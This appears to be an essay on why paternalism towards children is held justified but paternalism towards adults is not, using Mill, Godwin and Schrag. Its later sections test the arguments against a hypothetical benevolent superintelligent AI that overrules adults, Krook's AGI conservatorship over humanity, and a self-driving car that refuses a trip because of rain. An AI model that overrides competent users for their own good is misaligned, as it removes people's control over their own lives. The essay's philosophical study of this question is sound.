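# Why paternalism over children is thought justified when paternalism over adults is not

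## Setting out the comparison

Paternalism means interfering with a person, against her will or without regard to it, for her own good. Most people think it is right towards children and wrong towards competent adults, and much of law and family life depends on that difference. Philosophers have argued about what justifies the difference at least since John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) still shapes the debate. The answer matters for adults too, because a good reason for overruling children might also be a reason for someone much wiser than the average adult to overrule adults.

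### One patient, at fifteen and at eighteen

In the early 1990s, an English hospital was treating a boy of fifteen years and ten months for leukaemia. Conventional treatment gave him an 80 to 90% chance of full remission but required blood transfusions, which he and his parents refused as Jehovah's Witnesses. The hospital tried an alternative with a 60% chance. Two weeks later his chances had dropped to 40 or 50%, and the doctors feared a stroke, blindness or a heart attack. They asked a judge, Mr Justice Ward, for permission to transfuse him. Ward visited the boy, found him intelligent and calm about dying, and gave permission. Doctors transfused him against his wishes until he reached adulthood. He then refused further transfusions, as he was legally entitled to do, and later died of his illness. Dr Goold describes the case, known as Re E, in the 2021 Gresham College lecture *Children and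 Consent to Medical Treatment*.

Suppose the doctors had kept giving him transfusions after his eighteenth birthday, still to keep him alive. Most people would accept the transfusion at fifteen, perhaps uneasily, and condemn the one at eighteen. English law matches both judgements. A competent adult may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, and the Gresham College lecture mentions a woman who was free to refuse life-sustaining dialysis even though her reason was that she did not want to become old, ugly and poor. Re E makes an unusually clean comparison because the patient, the illness and the conviction stay the same, and only his age and any mental development over two years differ.

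### What counts as paternalism

In *Paternalism Towards Children*, the philosopher Kalle Grill (2018) divides paternalism into three components: some interference, some disregard for the person's will, and a benevolent reason. Re E has all three. The doctors interfered by giving the boy a transfusion, they went against his refusal, and they did it so that he would live. The boundaries of each component are disputed, and a few of these disputes matter for paternalism towards children.

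All writers count force and threats as interference, and most now add deception, withholding information and treating an unconscious patient. On the traditional view, open argument is not interference; Mill expressly allowed people to reason with a person, persuade her or plead with her. Nudges are harder to classify. A school that puts the salad at eye level and the cake on the bottom shelf changes what pupils eat without forbidding anything. Godwin (2020), in *Children’s Capacities and Paternalism*, leaves nudges aside and counts only benevolent force or coercion. The choice makes little difference here, since nearly all the cases in which children and adults are treated differently involve force or threats of force.

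Some philosophers count an act as paternalistic only if the person actually objects to it. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, requires only that she has not consented. His wider definition suits children better, because parents decide many things for a small child who has no view about them. Under both definitions, an act is not paternalistic if the person freely agrees to it.

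The benefit can be something the person already values. Grill points out that it is still paternalism to force someone to do what she thinks best for herself but lacks the willpower to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism distinguishes weak paternalists, who correct only a person's means, from strong paternalists, who would also correct her ends. A weak paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he wants to be safe but is careless about it, while a strong paternalist would do so even if, on reflection, he cares more about feeling the wind in his hair.

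Motives for interfering with children are often mixed. Compulsory schooling benefits a child's future neighbours as well as the child, and an early bedtime also gives her parents a rest. Almost everything a small child does affects the people who look after her, so a definition of paternalism restricted to conduct that concerns nobody else would exclude most of child-rearing. Grill sensibly rejects that restriction. An interference is paternalistic because of the reason for it, and a parent who confiscates a box of matches may have several reasons, one of them paternalistic.

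### The unsafe bridge

Mill imagined a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought that a bystander could seize the man and turn him back while hardly infringing his liberty, since liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river. Stopping him is soft paternalism, which prevents a choice that is not really voluntary, in this case because the man is mistaken about the bridge's safety.

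Dworkin extends the example in a way that shows the limit of soft paternalism. In his version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can explain the danger to him. The bystanders may hold him until they find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still means to cross, even to kill himself, a soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist may keep holding him, because she believes it is sometimes right to override a voluntary choice.

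Grill shows that we cannot simply assume that all paternalism towards children is soft. If it were, it would need no special defence, since soft paternalism is widely accepted for adults too. Grill draws on Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher who gave soft paternalism its standard form. Feinberg lists five kinds of factor that make a choice less voluntary: a lack of basic competence, coercion, subtle manipulation, ignorance, and temporary distortions such as exhaustion or drugs. Infants lack basic competence, but Feinberg clearly does not mean that older children do. Temporary distortions probably affect adults more. That leaves ignorance as the main candidate for what makes children's choices less voluntary than adults'. Grill doubts even this, because children's choices are mostly local ones that take less information to make. A child choosing a playmate, for example, may be better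 informed about her choice than an adult choosing shares.

Ignorance can also be remedied by telling the person. A soft paternalist at the bridge who could explain the danger would have to do so and then let the person cross. In Re E, however, Ward held that the boy did not understand how frightening it would be to fight for breath, yet agreed with the doctor that nobody needed to spell it out to him. Ward also thought that the boy's religion had conditioned his will, so that it might not be fully free. That could be a reason to call the refusal less than voluntary, but courts do not normally raise it against adult believers. The transfusion at fifteen therefore looks at least partly like hard paternalism, but most people accept it.

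### Mill's principle and his exception

Mill's liberty principle, the classic statement of the case against hard paternalism, is that society may use force or pressure on a person against his will only to stop him from harming others. Mill writes in *On Liberty* that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

Mill makes an exception in the next paragraph. The principle covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties", which leaves out children and anyone below the legal age of adulthood. He says that people who still need others to take care of them must be protected against their own actions as well as against injury from outside. This reverses the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to overrule an adult of sound mind has to justify it, whereas with a child, other things being equal, whoever objects has to make the case.

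Mill applies his reason for making an exception of children further than most modern readers would. "For the same reason", he also excludes what he calls backward societies, whose entire adult populations he regards as not yet of age. He thinks despotism over them is legitimate provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. Anyone ought to be careful about a reason of this kind, because Mill's version already covered adults whom he judged unready.

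Mill ends the exception once people can improve through "free and equal discussion". After that, nobody may compel them for their own good, however enlightened the ruler. But he rests the whole principle on utility, understood as the permanent interests of human beings, and declines to appeal to abstract rights. A defender who follows him therefore has to believe that compulsion leaves adults worse off in the long run. This is plausible for the rulers Mill had in mind, but less obvious for a ruler who really does know better.

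### Why a believer in equality has to defend the difference

Godwin uses the term "childhood relevance view" for the common belief that being a child can, by itself, change whether paternalism towards a person is justifiable. She uses "children" to mean minors old enough to put their wishes and beliefs into sentences. Babies raise a different problem, since their carers have to decide without knowing what the babies want, as doctors do with an unconscious patient.

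An example shows what the view commits people to. Two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, all eat in a way that puts them at the same risk of illness. Mild coercion would change the diet of all four. An educational web page would work for Betsy and Dorothy, who have good self-control around food, but not for Abby and Cathy, who don't. Someone who considered only their abilities would give Betsy and Dorothy the web page and treat Abby and Cathy alike, coercing both or neither. Many people would instead be willing to coerce Cathy, and perhaps Dorothy, but not Abby, even if they knew exactly how much self-control each of the four had.

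Such a pattern is no embarrassment to someone who believes in natural hierarchy. Plato and Aristotle, as Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, observes, took it for granted that people differ greatly in capacity and that a just society would reflect this. It is an embarrassment to anyone who holds that each person's interests count equally unless there is a special reason otherwise. Godwin describes three habits of thought that might lie behind the double standard:

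- People give less weight to a child's interest in escaping force and humiliation than to an adult's.
- They give more weight to a child's health and safety, so that the same injury seems a graver thing when a child suffers it.
- They judge the treatment of children by its results and the treatment of adults by their rights, so that "I turned out okay" passes as a defence of how one's parents behaved.

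All three give unequal weight to similar interests, and an egalitarian needs to explain why. One reply is that children have more years of life to lose. Godwin answers that if that were the reason, concern for a person's welfare would decline steadily with age, but it seems to drop sharply at the start of adulthood. The more common reply is that children lack abilities that adults have, and Godwin's main argument is that this reply fails too.

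Schrag reaches the same demand by tricking his readers. He describes the Namuh, a society supposedly discovered by an eighteenth-century explorer. Its stronger class, the Tluda, feeds and protects a weaker one, the Dlihc, but also commands it, chooses its religion, and punishes it on flimsy evidence without due process. The Tluda explain that the Dlihc cannot choose what is best for themselves and will one day go free. Readers who have condemned this arrangement then learn that the three names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards.

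Schrag thinks the promise of release hardly improves matters, because nobody has a right to bend another person to his will for a week, even for the sake of that person's future freedom. Onora O'Neill, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* entry summarises, gives that promise more weight. She argues that childhood differs from the condition of an oppressed group because it is a stage that everyone goes through and leaves. This is a serious answer to the complaint about equality, since everyone occupies both positions over a whole life, but it fails where the subordinate position lasts for life.

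### The superintelligent supervisor

A useful test is the imaginary case of a superintelligent supervisor, an AI that wishes people well, judges what is good for them far better than they do, and has the power to overrule them. The gap in judgement between the AI and the people in its charge is at least as wide as the one between an ordinary parent and a ten-year-old, and it lasts for life.

These features are stipulated to remove objections that would otherwise end the discussion early. Benevolence removes the fear of abuse. Schrag thought that if some adults acted as parents to others, exploitation would almost certainly follow, because the natural sympathy between parents and children would be missing. Superior judgement removes Mill's assumption that an adult is the best judge of her own interests, and power removes the worry that the interference will fail. Doubts about whether anybody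 could build such a system, or verify that it was benevolent, are excellent reasons for refusing a real candidate, but they don't settle whether people would accept for themselves the reasons they give for overruling children.

In 1977 Schrag imagined "farsighted individuals" who could see that ordinary adults would, twenty years on, bitterly regret their present choices about diet, the use of resources or family planning. If future happiness justifies sending a reluctant child to school, Schrag argued, such people could justly restrain adults as well. Recent writing about AI raises the question in a more practical form. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists as an open problem when an AI system may constrain, redirect or resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who hand over their decisions about dinner, votes,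 partners and jobs to a vastly more intelligent system because they are tired of deciding. In so far as people freely agree to this, it is not paternalism. The question of paternalism arises when a supervisor overrides people who refuse.

A supervisor this able could often succeed by explaining, which Mill's principle permits. The difficult cases are those in which an adult hears the explanation, understands it well enough, and still refuses. Overruling her would be hard paternalism. It might still be weak paternalism, because the supervisor could accept her existing ends and correct only how she pursues them. The objection that paternalism imposes alien values would then not apply.

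### Four questions for any justification

A justification for paternalism over children carries over to adults if, assuming it is sound, it would also justify overruling competent adults. Four questions help determine whether it does.

1. Does the ground really separate children from adults?
2. Is its standard threshold or comparative?
3. Does it need the condition to end?
4. What does it oblige the supervisor to do?

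To justify paternalism over children but not adults, Schrag wants a characteristic that separates older people from younger ones fairly sharply, is relevant to whether someone can live without paternalism, and appears near the age at which societies draw the line. Such a characteristic is harder to find than it might seem. Language is clearly relevant, but most children have a basic command of it by six. Puberty comes closer to the right age, but its relevance is unclear.

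The difference between threshold and comparative standards is probably the most important part of the comparison. A person meets a threshold standard by being able enough, however able others are. A learner who drives safely passes her driving test even if a racing driver would have done better. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a threshold for adults' decisions. An adult keeps the right to decide unless an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she cannot. Under a comparative standard, the right to decide depends on whether someone else would choose better. Parents would usually choose better than a young child. The supervisor would always choose better than anyone else, so a comparative justification for overruling children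 would also justify the supervisor in overruling every adult.

A threshold of ability protects adults from paternalism only if the reason for setting it at that level would still hold if more capable people appeared or life became more difficult. Godwin asks why the morally important line should fall at the abilities of an average person reaching the age of majority, when another group might be as far above that average as adults are above children. Schrag argues that if the line exists because people below it run too high a risk of disastrous choices, a more complicated world could raise it above most adults. He notes that this has already happened in one small area, since no adult may buy powerful drugs without a doctor's authorisation.

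The question of when control should end separates justifications that treat it as preparation for independence from those that would support it for as long as the person remains as she is. Some children have a terminal illness and will never grow up. If adults may still overrule such a child for her own good, as most people think they may, then at least part of the justification does not depend on her later becoming free of their control.

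As for obligations, a justification might require the supervisor to interfere or merely permit it to. It might also require the supervisor to consult people, teach them, or hand back control as soon as it can. Parents have duties of all these kinds, so anyone who justifies the supervisor's authority by comparing it to a parent's must accept that the supervisor has these duties too.

### The justifications

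Philosophers have offered several grounds for treating children differently, and some of them combine more than one.

- The argument from incompetence is that children cannot yet understand choices, weigh them and act on the result well enough to look after themselves.
- According to the argument from an unsettled will, which Tamar Schapiro has developed from Kant, a child has no stable standpoint of her own from which to accept or reject her impulses, so that adults who overrule her do not override a will in the full sense.
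- Defenders of interest protection, among them Harry Brighouse, hold that children's rights guard their welfare first and come to guard their choices only later.
- The caretaker thesis, as David Archard calls it, is that adults should choose for children as the children would choose if they were competent; John Rawls gives guardians a rule of this sort.
- Andrew Franklin-Hall argues from the stage of life: an adolescent may already be autonomous and still be at a point where adults may deny her certain choices.
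- The argument from parenthood is that parents have a special role and special duties towards their own children, though Godwin objects that this settles at most who may overrule a child, and leaves open when anyone may.

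## Testing the argument from incompetence

The most common reason people give for overruling a child is that she would otherwise choose badly. She might run into the road after a ball or stay up until midnight before an exam, so adults who can foresee the consequences step in. The argument from incompetence generalises from such cases to the claim that children cannot yet look after themselves, so somebody else should choose for them, while competent adults can and should be left alone.

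### Why bad choices might justify control

Mill supplied the adult half of this argument. Gerald Dworkin, in an early essay also called *Paternalism* (1972), separates two strands in it. The first is that interfering with adults will usually do more harm than good. An ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and she cares more than almost anyone else how her life goes. A society that overrules her has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit her case. The second strand is that choosing for oneself has value apart from its results. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life was the best for him "because it is his own mode", even if somebody could think of a wiser one.

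The argument about results is easily reversed for children. A small child knows little about the circumstances she will live in later. Her parents know her well, care a great deal about her and have seen more of the world, so their interference is more likely to do good. In Dworkin's version, children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions. For example, they find it very hard to put off a pleasure for long. He thinks parents have a duty to restrict children because the dangers children face can do permanent damage, but within limits set by what the child will later come to accept.

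In a 1980 reply to Schrag, Geoffrey Scarre narrowed the argument, holding that paternalism is justified when a person is not acting on proper rational consideration and stands to lose something good as a result. Neither condition depends on age. Children meet both more often than adults do, but an adult who gambles away his rent meets them too.

The strand about the value of choosing cannot be reversed in the same way. If choosing is good for people however unwisely they choose, it is hard to see why it should not be good for a ten-year-old who can explain her reasons. Schrag argues that opponents of paternalism must therefore give up either the claim that choice has this independent value or paternalism towards every child who can speak and give reasons. Tamar Schapiro, whose account comes next, avoids this dilemma by denying that children make choices of their own in the full sense. Anyone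 who argues only that children choose badly cannot give this reply and has to rely on results.

Dworkin points out that an appeal to results can support only a presumption against interfering with adults. James Fitzjames Stephen, one of Mill's Victorian critics, objected that Mill had not proved that most adults know their interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. Mill himself, discussing government intervention more generally, allowed "very large and conspicuous exceptions" to the maxim that people understand their own business best.

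After explaining why parents may overrule children, Dworkin observes that adults also know they have irrational tendencies and gaps in their knowledge. He argues that sensible adults would therefore take out "social insurance policies" that let the state restrain them from certain dangerous and irreversible choices. He thinks they might accept restrictions on addictive drugs and an enforced waiting period before suicide. As safeguards, he would require the authorities to bear a heavy burden of proof and to use the least restrictive method available, even when it costs more.

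He wants the safeguards partly because of the "ignorance, ill-will, and stupidity" found among lawmakers. The superintelligent supervisor has none of these failings, and it could usually meet the burden of proof because it would be right about the harm. Only the rule requiring the least restrictive method would still limit it much, and that rule governs how it interferes more than whether it may.

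### Deciding, and carrying out a decision

"Choosing badly" covers two failings, which Godwin distinguishes with a story about a town. An official has good evidence that three townspeople will develop type 2 diabetes if they keep eating so much sugar. He can issue an injunction ordering a person to agree to change her diet, and he can put her on a list of people who may not be sold sugary food in shops.

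Townsperson A believes that diet has nothing to do with diabetes, despite everything the official has shown her. She lacks the capacity to make this decision well. The injunction and the list would humiliate her, but might still leave her better off.

Townsperson B accepts the evidence and decides to eat less sugar, but cannot resist it. An injunction would be pointless, since she already agrees, but the list would help her. If she asks to go on it, nobody is treating her paternalistically. She may refuse, though, because people who know what they ought to do don't always welcome being made to do it.

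Townsperson C accepts the evidence, changes her diet and keeps to it. Both measures would humiliate her and gain her nothing.

Godwin calls the reasoning behind these verdicts a "paternalistic calculus". Overruling someone for her own good can be justified only if it benefits her more than the coercion harms her. The benefit must be measured against what she would have managed without interference. C would gain nothing from either measure, so any humiliation rules out both.

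This explains well enough why people find fewer occasions for paternalism towards adults, who are in C's position more often than children are, but it does not rule out paternalism towards adults. An adult may have the relevant capacities for one problem and lack them for another. Many twelve-year-olds can keep out of traffic without help, while many adults cannot give up cigarettes. Godwin notes that most adults who diet to lose weight eventually regain it, which suggests that a very large number of them are in B's position, yet hardly anyone concludes that the authorities should control what they eat.

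A defender of the argument therefore needs a broader deficiency that affects most of a child's decisions. Defenders usually claim that children cannot appreciate their future interests and cannot control their impulses. Godwin distinguishes a strong version of each claim, that children lack the ability entirely, from a weak version, that they have less of it than adults. Experiments in which most three-year-olds plan for a future need count against the strong version for all but the youngest children. The weak version may well be true, but it describes a difference of degree, and such differences also exist among adults.

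Schrag had already found the same problem with rationality in general. If being rational means understanding one's situation, seeing the alternatives, weighing them and acting accordingly, it obviously bears on whether someone needs protection. But it develops so gradually that it gives no reason to draw the line around 21, the traditional age of majority, rather than around 11 or 31. Schrag draws a comparison with dawn, where nobody can name the minute when night ends but everyone can see that something changes between four and seven in the morning.

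The psychologist Jean Piaget described a more exact threshold, the stage of "formal operations". It begins at about twelve, and people who reach it can carry out specified logical tasks, such as working out what affects the swing of a pendulum. Schrag replies that it is also less relevant. Some people who can do the logic are hopeless at running their lives, while others manage well without it, and there was already evidence that many adults never reach the stage.

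### The infected foot

Godwin's best example removes any difference in results between the child and the adult. A patient of 12 and a patient of 42 arrive at a hospital with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of surviving with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance if surgeons amputate the foot. Both refuse the amputation, saying that they recognise the risk but would rather take their chances than lose the foot.

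The doctor questions both patients and finds that they can handle the numbers, understand what death is and know that people live fairly normal lives with a prosthetic foot. Neither has an athletic ambition or a job that makes a foot unusually valuable. The doctor tells both that they are making a poor choice, but says that only the older patient's choice must be respected.

To work out what would make the choice poor, let death count as 0, life with both feet as 1, and life with one foot as *v*, the value a patient puts on it. Assume that antibiotics save the foot whenever they save the patient.

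- Antibiotics only: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Amputation: 0.99 × *v* + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99*v*

Refusing the amputation is the better bet if 0.5 is greater than 0.99*v*, which means if *v* is below about 0.505.

| Value of life with one foot (*v*) | Expected value of amputation | Expected value of antibiotics | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.5 | Amputation |
| 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.5 | Amputation |
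| 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.5 | About equal |
| 0.4 | 0.396 | 0.5 | Antibiotics |

A value of 0.505 is so low that someone who had already lost a foot, and who valued her life at that figure, would accept an operation to restore the foot even if it had a 49% chance of killing her. Few people would take that risk, so the doctor has good reason to suspect a mistake. But a patient who really does value life with one foot at 0.4 has made no error in refusing. A Jehovah's Witness who regards a life saved by transfusion as worse than death gives that life a negative value, so no improvement in the survival rate would make the treatment worth having.

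Knowing the odds better does not settle what *v* should be. The patients could know the survival statistics as well as the surgeon does and still disagree with her. Learning more about life with a prosthesis might change their minds, and somebody ought to tell them about it, but neither patient has lived that life. Godwin cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that adults regularly face decisions of this kind. Nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one, for example, and becoming one may change what a person values. Lack of experience is therefore a handicap for the 42-year-old too, though perhaps a smaller one.

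The child's extra years do not change the result either. She has more life to lose if she dies, but also more years to spend with one foot if she has the operation. If the value of each outcome grows in proportion to the years left, the extra years cancel out and the dividing line stays at 0.505. If she is mistaken, she would lose more in total than an adult would. That is a reason to take more care over her case, but it is not evidence that she has judged it less well.

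Dworkin would say that people can weigh their own values incorrectly. He describes a man who knows all the statistics about car accidents, has ordinary plans and no taste for danger, and still thinks that the inconvenience of fastening a seat belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin expects that the man's calculations will prove inconsistent somewhere. The doctor could look for the same kind of inconsistency in a patient. A patient who says that *v* is 0.4 but would refuse the 49% gamble to get a foot back has contradicted herself. This test is sensible, and some refusals would fail it, but adults can fail it as easily as children, and doctors don't normally give it to adults.

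### Godwin's dilemma, and ways out of it

Suppose the younger patient asks why the doctor respects only the older one's refusal. If the doctor cites the quality of the choice, she should override both refusals or neither, since the two patients made the same choice for the same reason. If she cites abilities that the adult has and the child lacks, she has to explain why they matter when they led the adult to no better a decision. This is harder still because the right to refuse treatment mainly protects patients whose doctors think they are making a mistake, so it can hardly rest on a belief that adults choose best.

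One response is to doubt that a doctor could know as much as the example supposes. A twelve-year-old who says the right things in a short interview may be repeating a parent's words, or may feel differently tomorrow, and age is a convenient substitute for information that nobody has time to collect. Godwin replies that institutions do collect such information when they want it. States test would-be drivers one by one, and courts hold hearings before they appoint a guardian for an adult, sometimes with authority over only one area of her life. But institutions mostly assess people individually only above a certain age. The appeal to convenience also cannot explain why people would still refuse to coerce Abby, the adult whose poor self-control around food they *know* about. Convenience may excuse some age limits, but it does not explain the moral difference between children and adults that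 those limits are supposed to reflect.

Grill replies that the difference is one of degree. Children are generally less prudent than adults and less vulnerable to the harms of interference, and both considerations tend to favour paternalism towards them. Godwin would dispute the claim about harm. Some people say that treating adults like children degrades them, but that children cannot be degraded by the same treatment. Godwin answers that whether a treatment degrades someone usually depends on how that person experiences it, and children often say they do not want to be treated like children.

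She is surely right about a twelve-year-old facing an amputation against her will. Her point is weaker for a four-year-old sent to bed, who may have forgotten about it by morning. Adults may also lose more when someone overrules them, because they have built jobs, marriages and plans on earlier decisions. The reply by degrees therefore survives in part, but it supports only what Grill claims for it, which is many particular interferences with children rather than a blanket permission. It also supports some interference with adults where the gain is large and the imposition small, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt.

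A third response is that the adult's abilities qualify her to be in charge of her own medical care, even if they do not improve this particular decision. Her authority covers the decisions she gets wrong, because it would be worth very little if it lapsed whenever she used it badly. Similarly, an adult who has passed her driving test keeps her licence when she parks badly, even though a child who parks perfectly does not get one.

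This is the best answer to Godwin, since it explains how abilities can matter to a choice even when they have not improved it. But it still needs an account of which abilities qualify a person and why. On any reasonable account of the abilities needed for medical decisions, the twelve-year-old in the example seems to have them. A defender who gives this answer should therefore be ready to let some children refuse some treatments. She can then justify overruling only people who lack certain abilities, most of whom will be young.

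Schrag defended a firm boundary for a different reason. He found no sharp difference to support one, but thought society should keep it anyway, perhaps at fourteen or fifteen, because dropping it would weaken an important barrier against the spread of paternalism. He admitted that this might resemble a "noble lie", although one that everybody would believe for their own good. He called it a gamble that most adults will run their own lives better than most children would, but thought it close to a certainty compared with gambling on finding a benevolent ruler. The argument is reasonable for human rulers, but it gives no protection against a supervisor whose benevolence is taken as given.

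### Enhanced people and ordinary ones

The argument from incompetence does not depend on childhood being temporary. If an inability to manage one's own affairs justifies control, it does so for as long as the inability lasts, and guardianship of an adult with a severe intellectual disability may last for life. Whether the argument applies to adults therefore depends on what counts as such an inability.

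In a 2009 book chapter cited in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. He imagined a future in which most people have used technology to enhance their cognitive abilities and a minority have not. At present, a majority with normal abilities restricts the liberties of people it judges cognitively incompetent, for their own good. Wikler argued that the enhanced majority would be justified in doing the same to the unenhanced, even though the unenhanced would be as able as most adults are now.

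Gentzel (2023) replies that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but gives enhanced people no such authority over normal ones. He suggests that liberalism could therefore be valuable to disadvantaged groups if enhancement made existing inequalities worse.

Symbols make the disagreement easier to see. Let *c* be a person's competence at some kind of decision, *s* the competence of whoever might overrule her, and *t* a threshold.

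- Under a threshold standard, others may overrule her only if *c* is less than *t*.
- Under a comparative standard, others may overrule her if *c* is less than *s*, provided that the gain exceeds the harm of coercion.

The threshold standard does not depend on *s*. However able an enhanced neighbour or a superintelligent supervisor becomes, the increase moves no one across *t*. This is why Gentzel's reply works if competence is a threshold. Under a comparative standard, each increase in *s* brings more people and more decisions under control.

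Godwin's calculus is already comparative, because it measures the benefit of interfering by the difference between what would happen with interference and without it. She offers it only as a necessary condition for justified paternalism. Parents who think it is enough that their child will be better off are treating it as sufficient, and a supervisor could do the same for an adult. Suppose the 42-year-old puts *v* at 0.4, but the supervisor can tell that she would adapt and that life with one foot would be worth 0.9 to her. Amputation is worth 0.891 and antibiotics 0.5, so forcing the operation on her gains 0.391. On that reasoning, it would be justified unless the coercion itself harmed her by more than 39% of the value of a life with both feet.

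She could reply that the supervisor has no business replacing her 0.4 with its 0.9. Whether that reply is any good depends on what *v* is. If *v* is a forecast of how well her life would go for her, she may be wrong about it, and a better forecaster could correct her. If *v* partly expresses what she has decided to care about, there may be nothing for the supervisor to correct. Mill's two strands have different implications here. In the strand about results, Mill treats the individual as the best-informed witness to her own good, so a better witness could replace her. In the strand about choosing, she has the authority to decide even if someone else is better informed.

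Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* describes what the comparative standard would mean for everyone. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a judge transfers a person's power to manage her money, property and life choices to a guardian. The system is fully aligned with human interests and makes faster and better decisions than people could. Krook writes that it would be justified in taking over because people would decide worse.

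He does not welcome the prospect. He compares the people in it to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery liked to describe, and holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He also imagines a self-driving car, built to prevent harm, that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. The car is also protecting other road users, so this is not purely paternalism, but it suggests what daily life would be like. The owner understands that wet roads are dangerous, but the car assesses the danger better than she does.

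The analogy with conservatorship supports more protection for people than Krook allows. Courts treat conservatorship as a last resort for people who cannot protect their own interests. A man cannot obtain one over his sister by showing that he would manage her money better than she does, though many brothers could probably show this. Krook takes a rule about people who cannot manage their affairs and applies it to people who would manage them less well than someone else. A legal system that adopted his premise would place most citizens under conservatorship, because an accountant would manage their money better.

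Still, his main example points to a real weakness in thresholds. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. By Krook's account, her father controlled her finances, work and daily schedule, and even whether she could marry or have children. For much of that time, she toured the world and performed complicated choreography. A court's finding about a person's ability to handle money is weak evidence about her ability to decide whether to have a child. A threshold protects people only if others apply it separately to each kind of decision and keep checking whether the person meets it.

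### Keeping the threshold where it is

Even under a threshold standard, *t* can rise, because the competence someone needs depends on how difficult the decision is. An enhanced majority could therefore take control without adopting the comparative standard. It could write contracts, run markets and design medical treatments for people like itself, until an unenhanced person could no longer understand the information relevant to an ordinary decision. England's test of mental capacity would still protect her, because it also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, but she would fail a test of understanding alone, even though her mind had not changed. This is a more serious version of Schrag's worry that a complicated world could put most adults below the threshold.

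However, the majority would have created much of that difficulty itself. People who have made a decision hard for others to understand can often make it easier, and a difficulty that they could remove gives them a poor claim to authority. English law partly reflects this. Under the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her do so have failed, and an explanation in simple language may be all the help she needs. An abler supervisor should be better at explaining, so a superintelligence that found most adults incapable of understanding their choices would have reason to suspect its own explanations.

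Some decisions might be too hard for people to understand, however well they are explained. Even then, people can decide whom to trust, as they do now with surgeons and pilots. Choosing an adviser takes much less knowledge than giving the advice. A person who can choose sensibly, and can dismiss the adviser later, keeps a good deal of control and is not subject to paternalism.

Requiring a person to be more competent before she may make a riskier decision can have an odd result. In the case of the infected foot, accepting the amputation carries a 1% risk of death and refusing it carries a 50% risk. Under this rule, the same patient with the same understanding could be competent to accept the amputation but not to refuse it. She would then be free to do only what the doctor recommends.

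Higher stakes do justify checking more carefully whether she has passed the test. The doctor can question her again the next day, when she is less feverish, and make sure nobody is pressuring her. Dworkin's waiting period before suicide works this way. It gives time to find out whether the decision is considered, then leaves the person free to act. A supervisor that followed this rule could delay an adult's dangerous choice, but could not keep delaying it until she changed her mind.

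None of this fully answers a critic who cares only about results. She will find any threshold arbitrary, because a person just above it may choose badly almost as often as a person just below it, and both would do better under the supervisor. A defender can reply that human beings set thresholds because they cannot trust one another with comparative judgements, but that reason does not apply to a supervisor who is stipulated to be benevolent and skilled. The defender is left to claim that someone who can understand and weigh a choice is entitled to make it, however it turns out. This claim gives adults solid protection, but it abandons the original argument because it depends on who is entitled to choose rather than on how well they choose.

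### Incompetence that supervision produces

Even a fixed threshold may not protect people for long. Feinberg warned that if the state treats adults as children, they will in time become like children, and that people who have lost the right to choose for themselves soon lose the power of rational judgement. In the symbols used earlier, *c* falls below *t*. A supervisor might begin by overruling competent people without justification, and after some years be able to point to incompetence that was by then real.

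Krook expects something like this to happen without compulsion, through what he calls de-skilling. He compares skills to muscles, which waste away when people stop using them. As evidence, he cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. The more confident they were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported, and their effort moved towards checking and combining what it produced. In another study he cites, one student said she could no longer spell because she relied on autocorrect, while another student denied that such systems had affected his abilities.

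This is weak evidence for Feinberg's warning. The workers reported on their own thinking, the survey found an association, not a cause, and putting less effort into a task is different from losing the ability to do it. The workers had also chosen to use the tools. People whom a supervisor overruled would be worse off in one respect, because they could not decide to practise the skill again when they noticed it slipping.

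If only results matter, this loss of the ability to decide gives a benevolent supervisor little reason to hold back. On that view, the ability is valuable because it leads to good decisions, and the supervisor can ensure those without it. The loss would matter greatly if the supervisor ever failed or went away. But anyone who thinks it is serious even while the supervisor is working well must think that being able to run one's own life is worth something apart from the results.

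The same thing can happen to children. A girl whose parents make every decision for her will reach eighteen with little practice at making her own, and they may then cite her helplessness as a reason to carry on. Mill considered whether society should protect adults who are no more capable of governing themselves than children are. He answered that society had their whole childhood to make them capable of rational conduct, and that if it let large numbers of them grow up as mere children, it had itself to blame. The supervisor would be in the same position towards any adult whose judgement had weakened in its care. It would owe her practice at making decisions, including some she would get wrong.

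## Testing the argument from an unsettled will

The argument from incompetence ended up relying on a different claim, that some people are entitled to make their own choices however badly those choices turn out. The Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro begins with that claim and asks how children could be an exception to it. In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) describes treating someone like a child as acting as if that person's life were not quite their own to lead. She thinks this is wrong unless the person really is a child, so she has to say what a child is, and she answers that a child does not yet have a settled will.

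### Good choices and one's own choices

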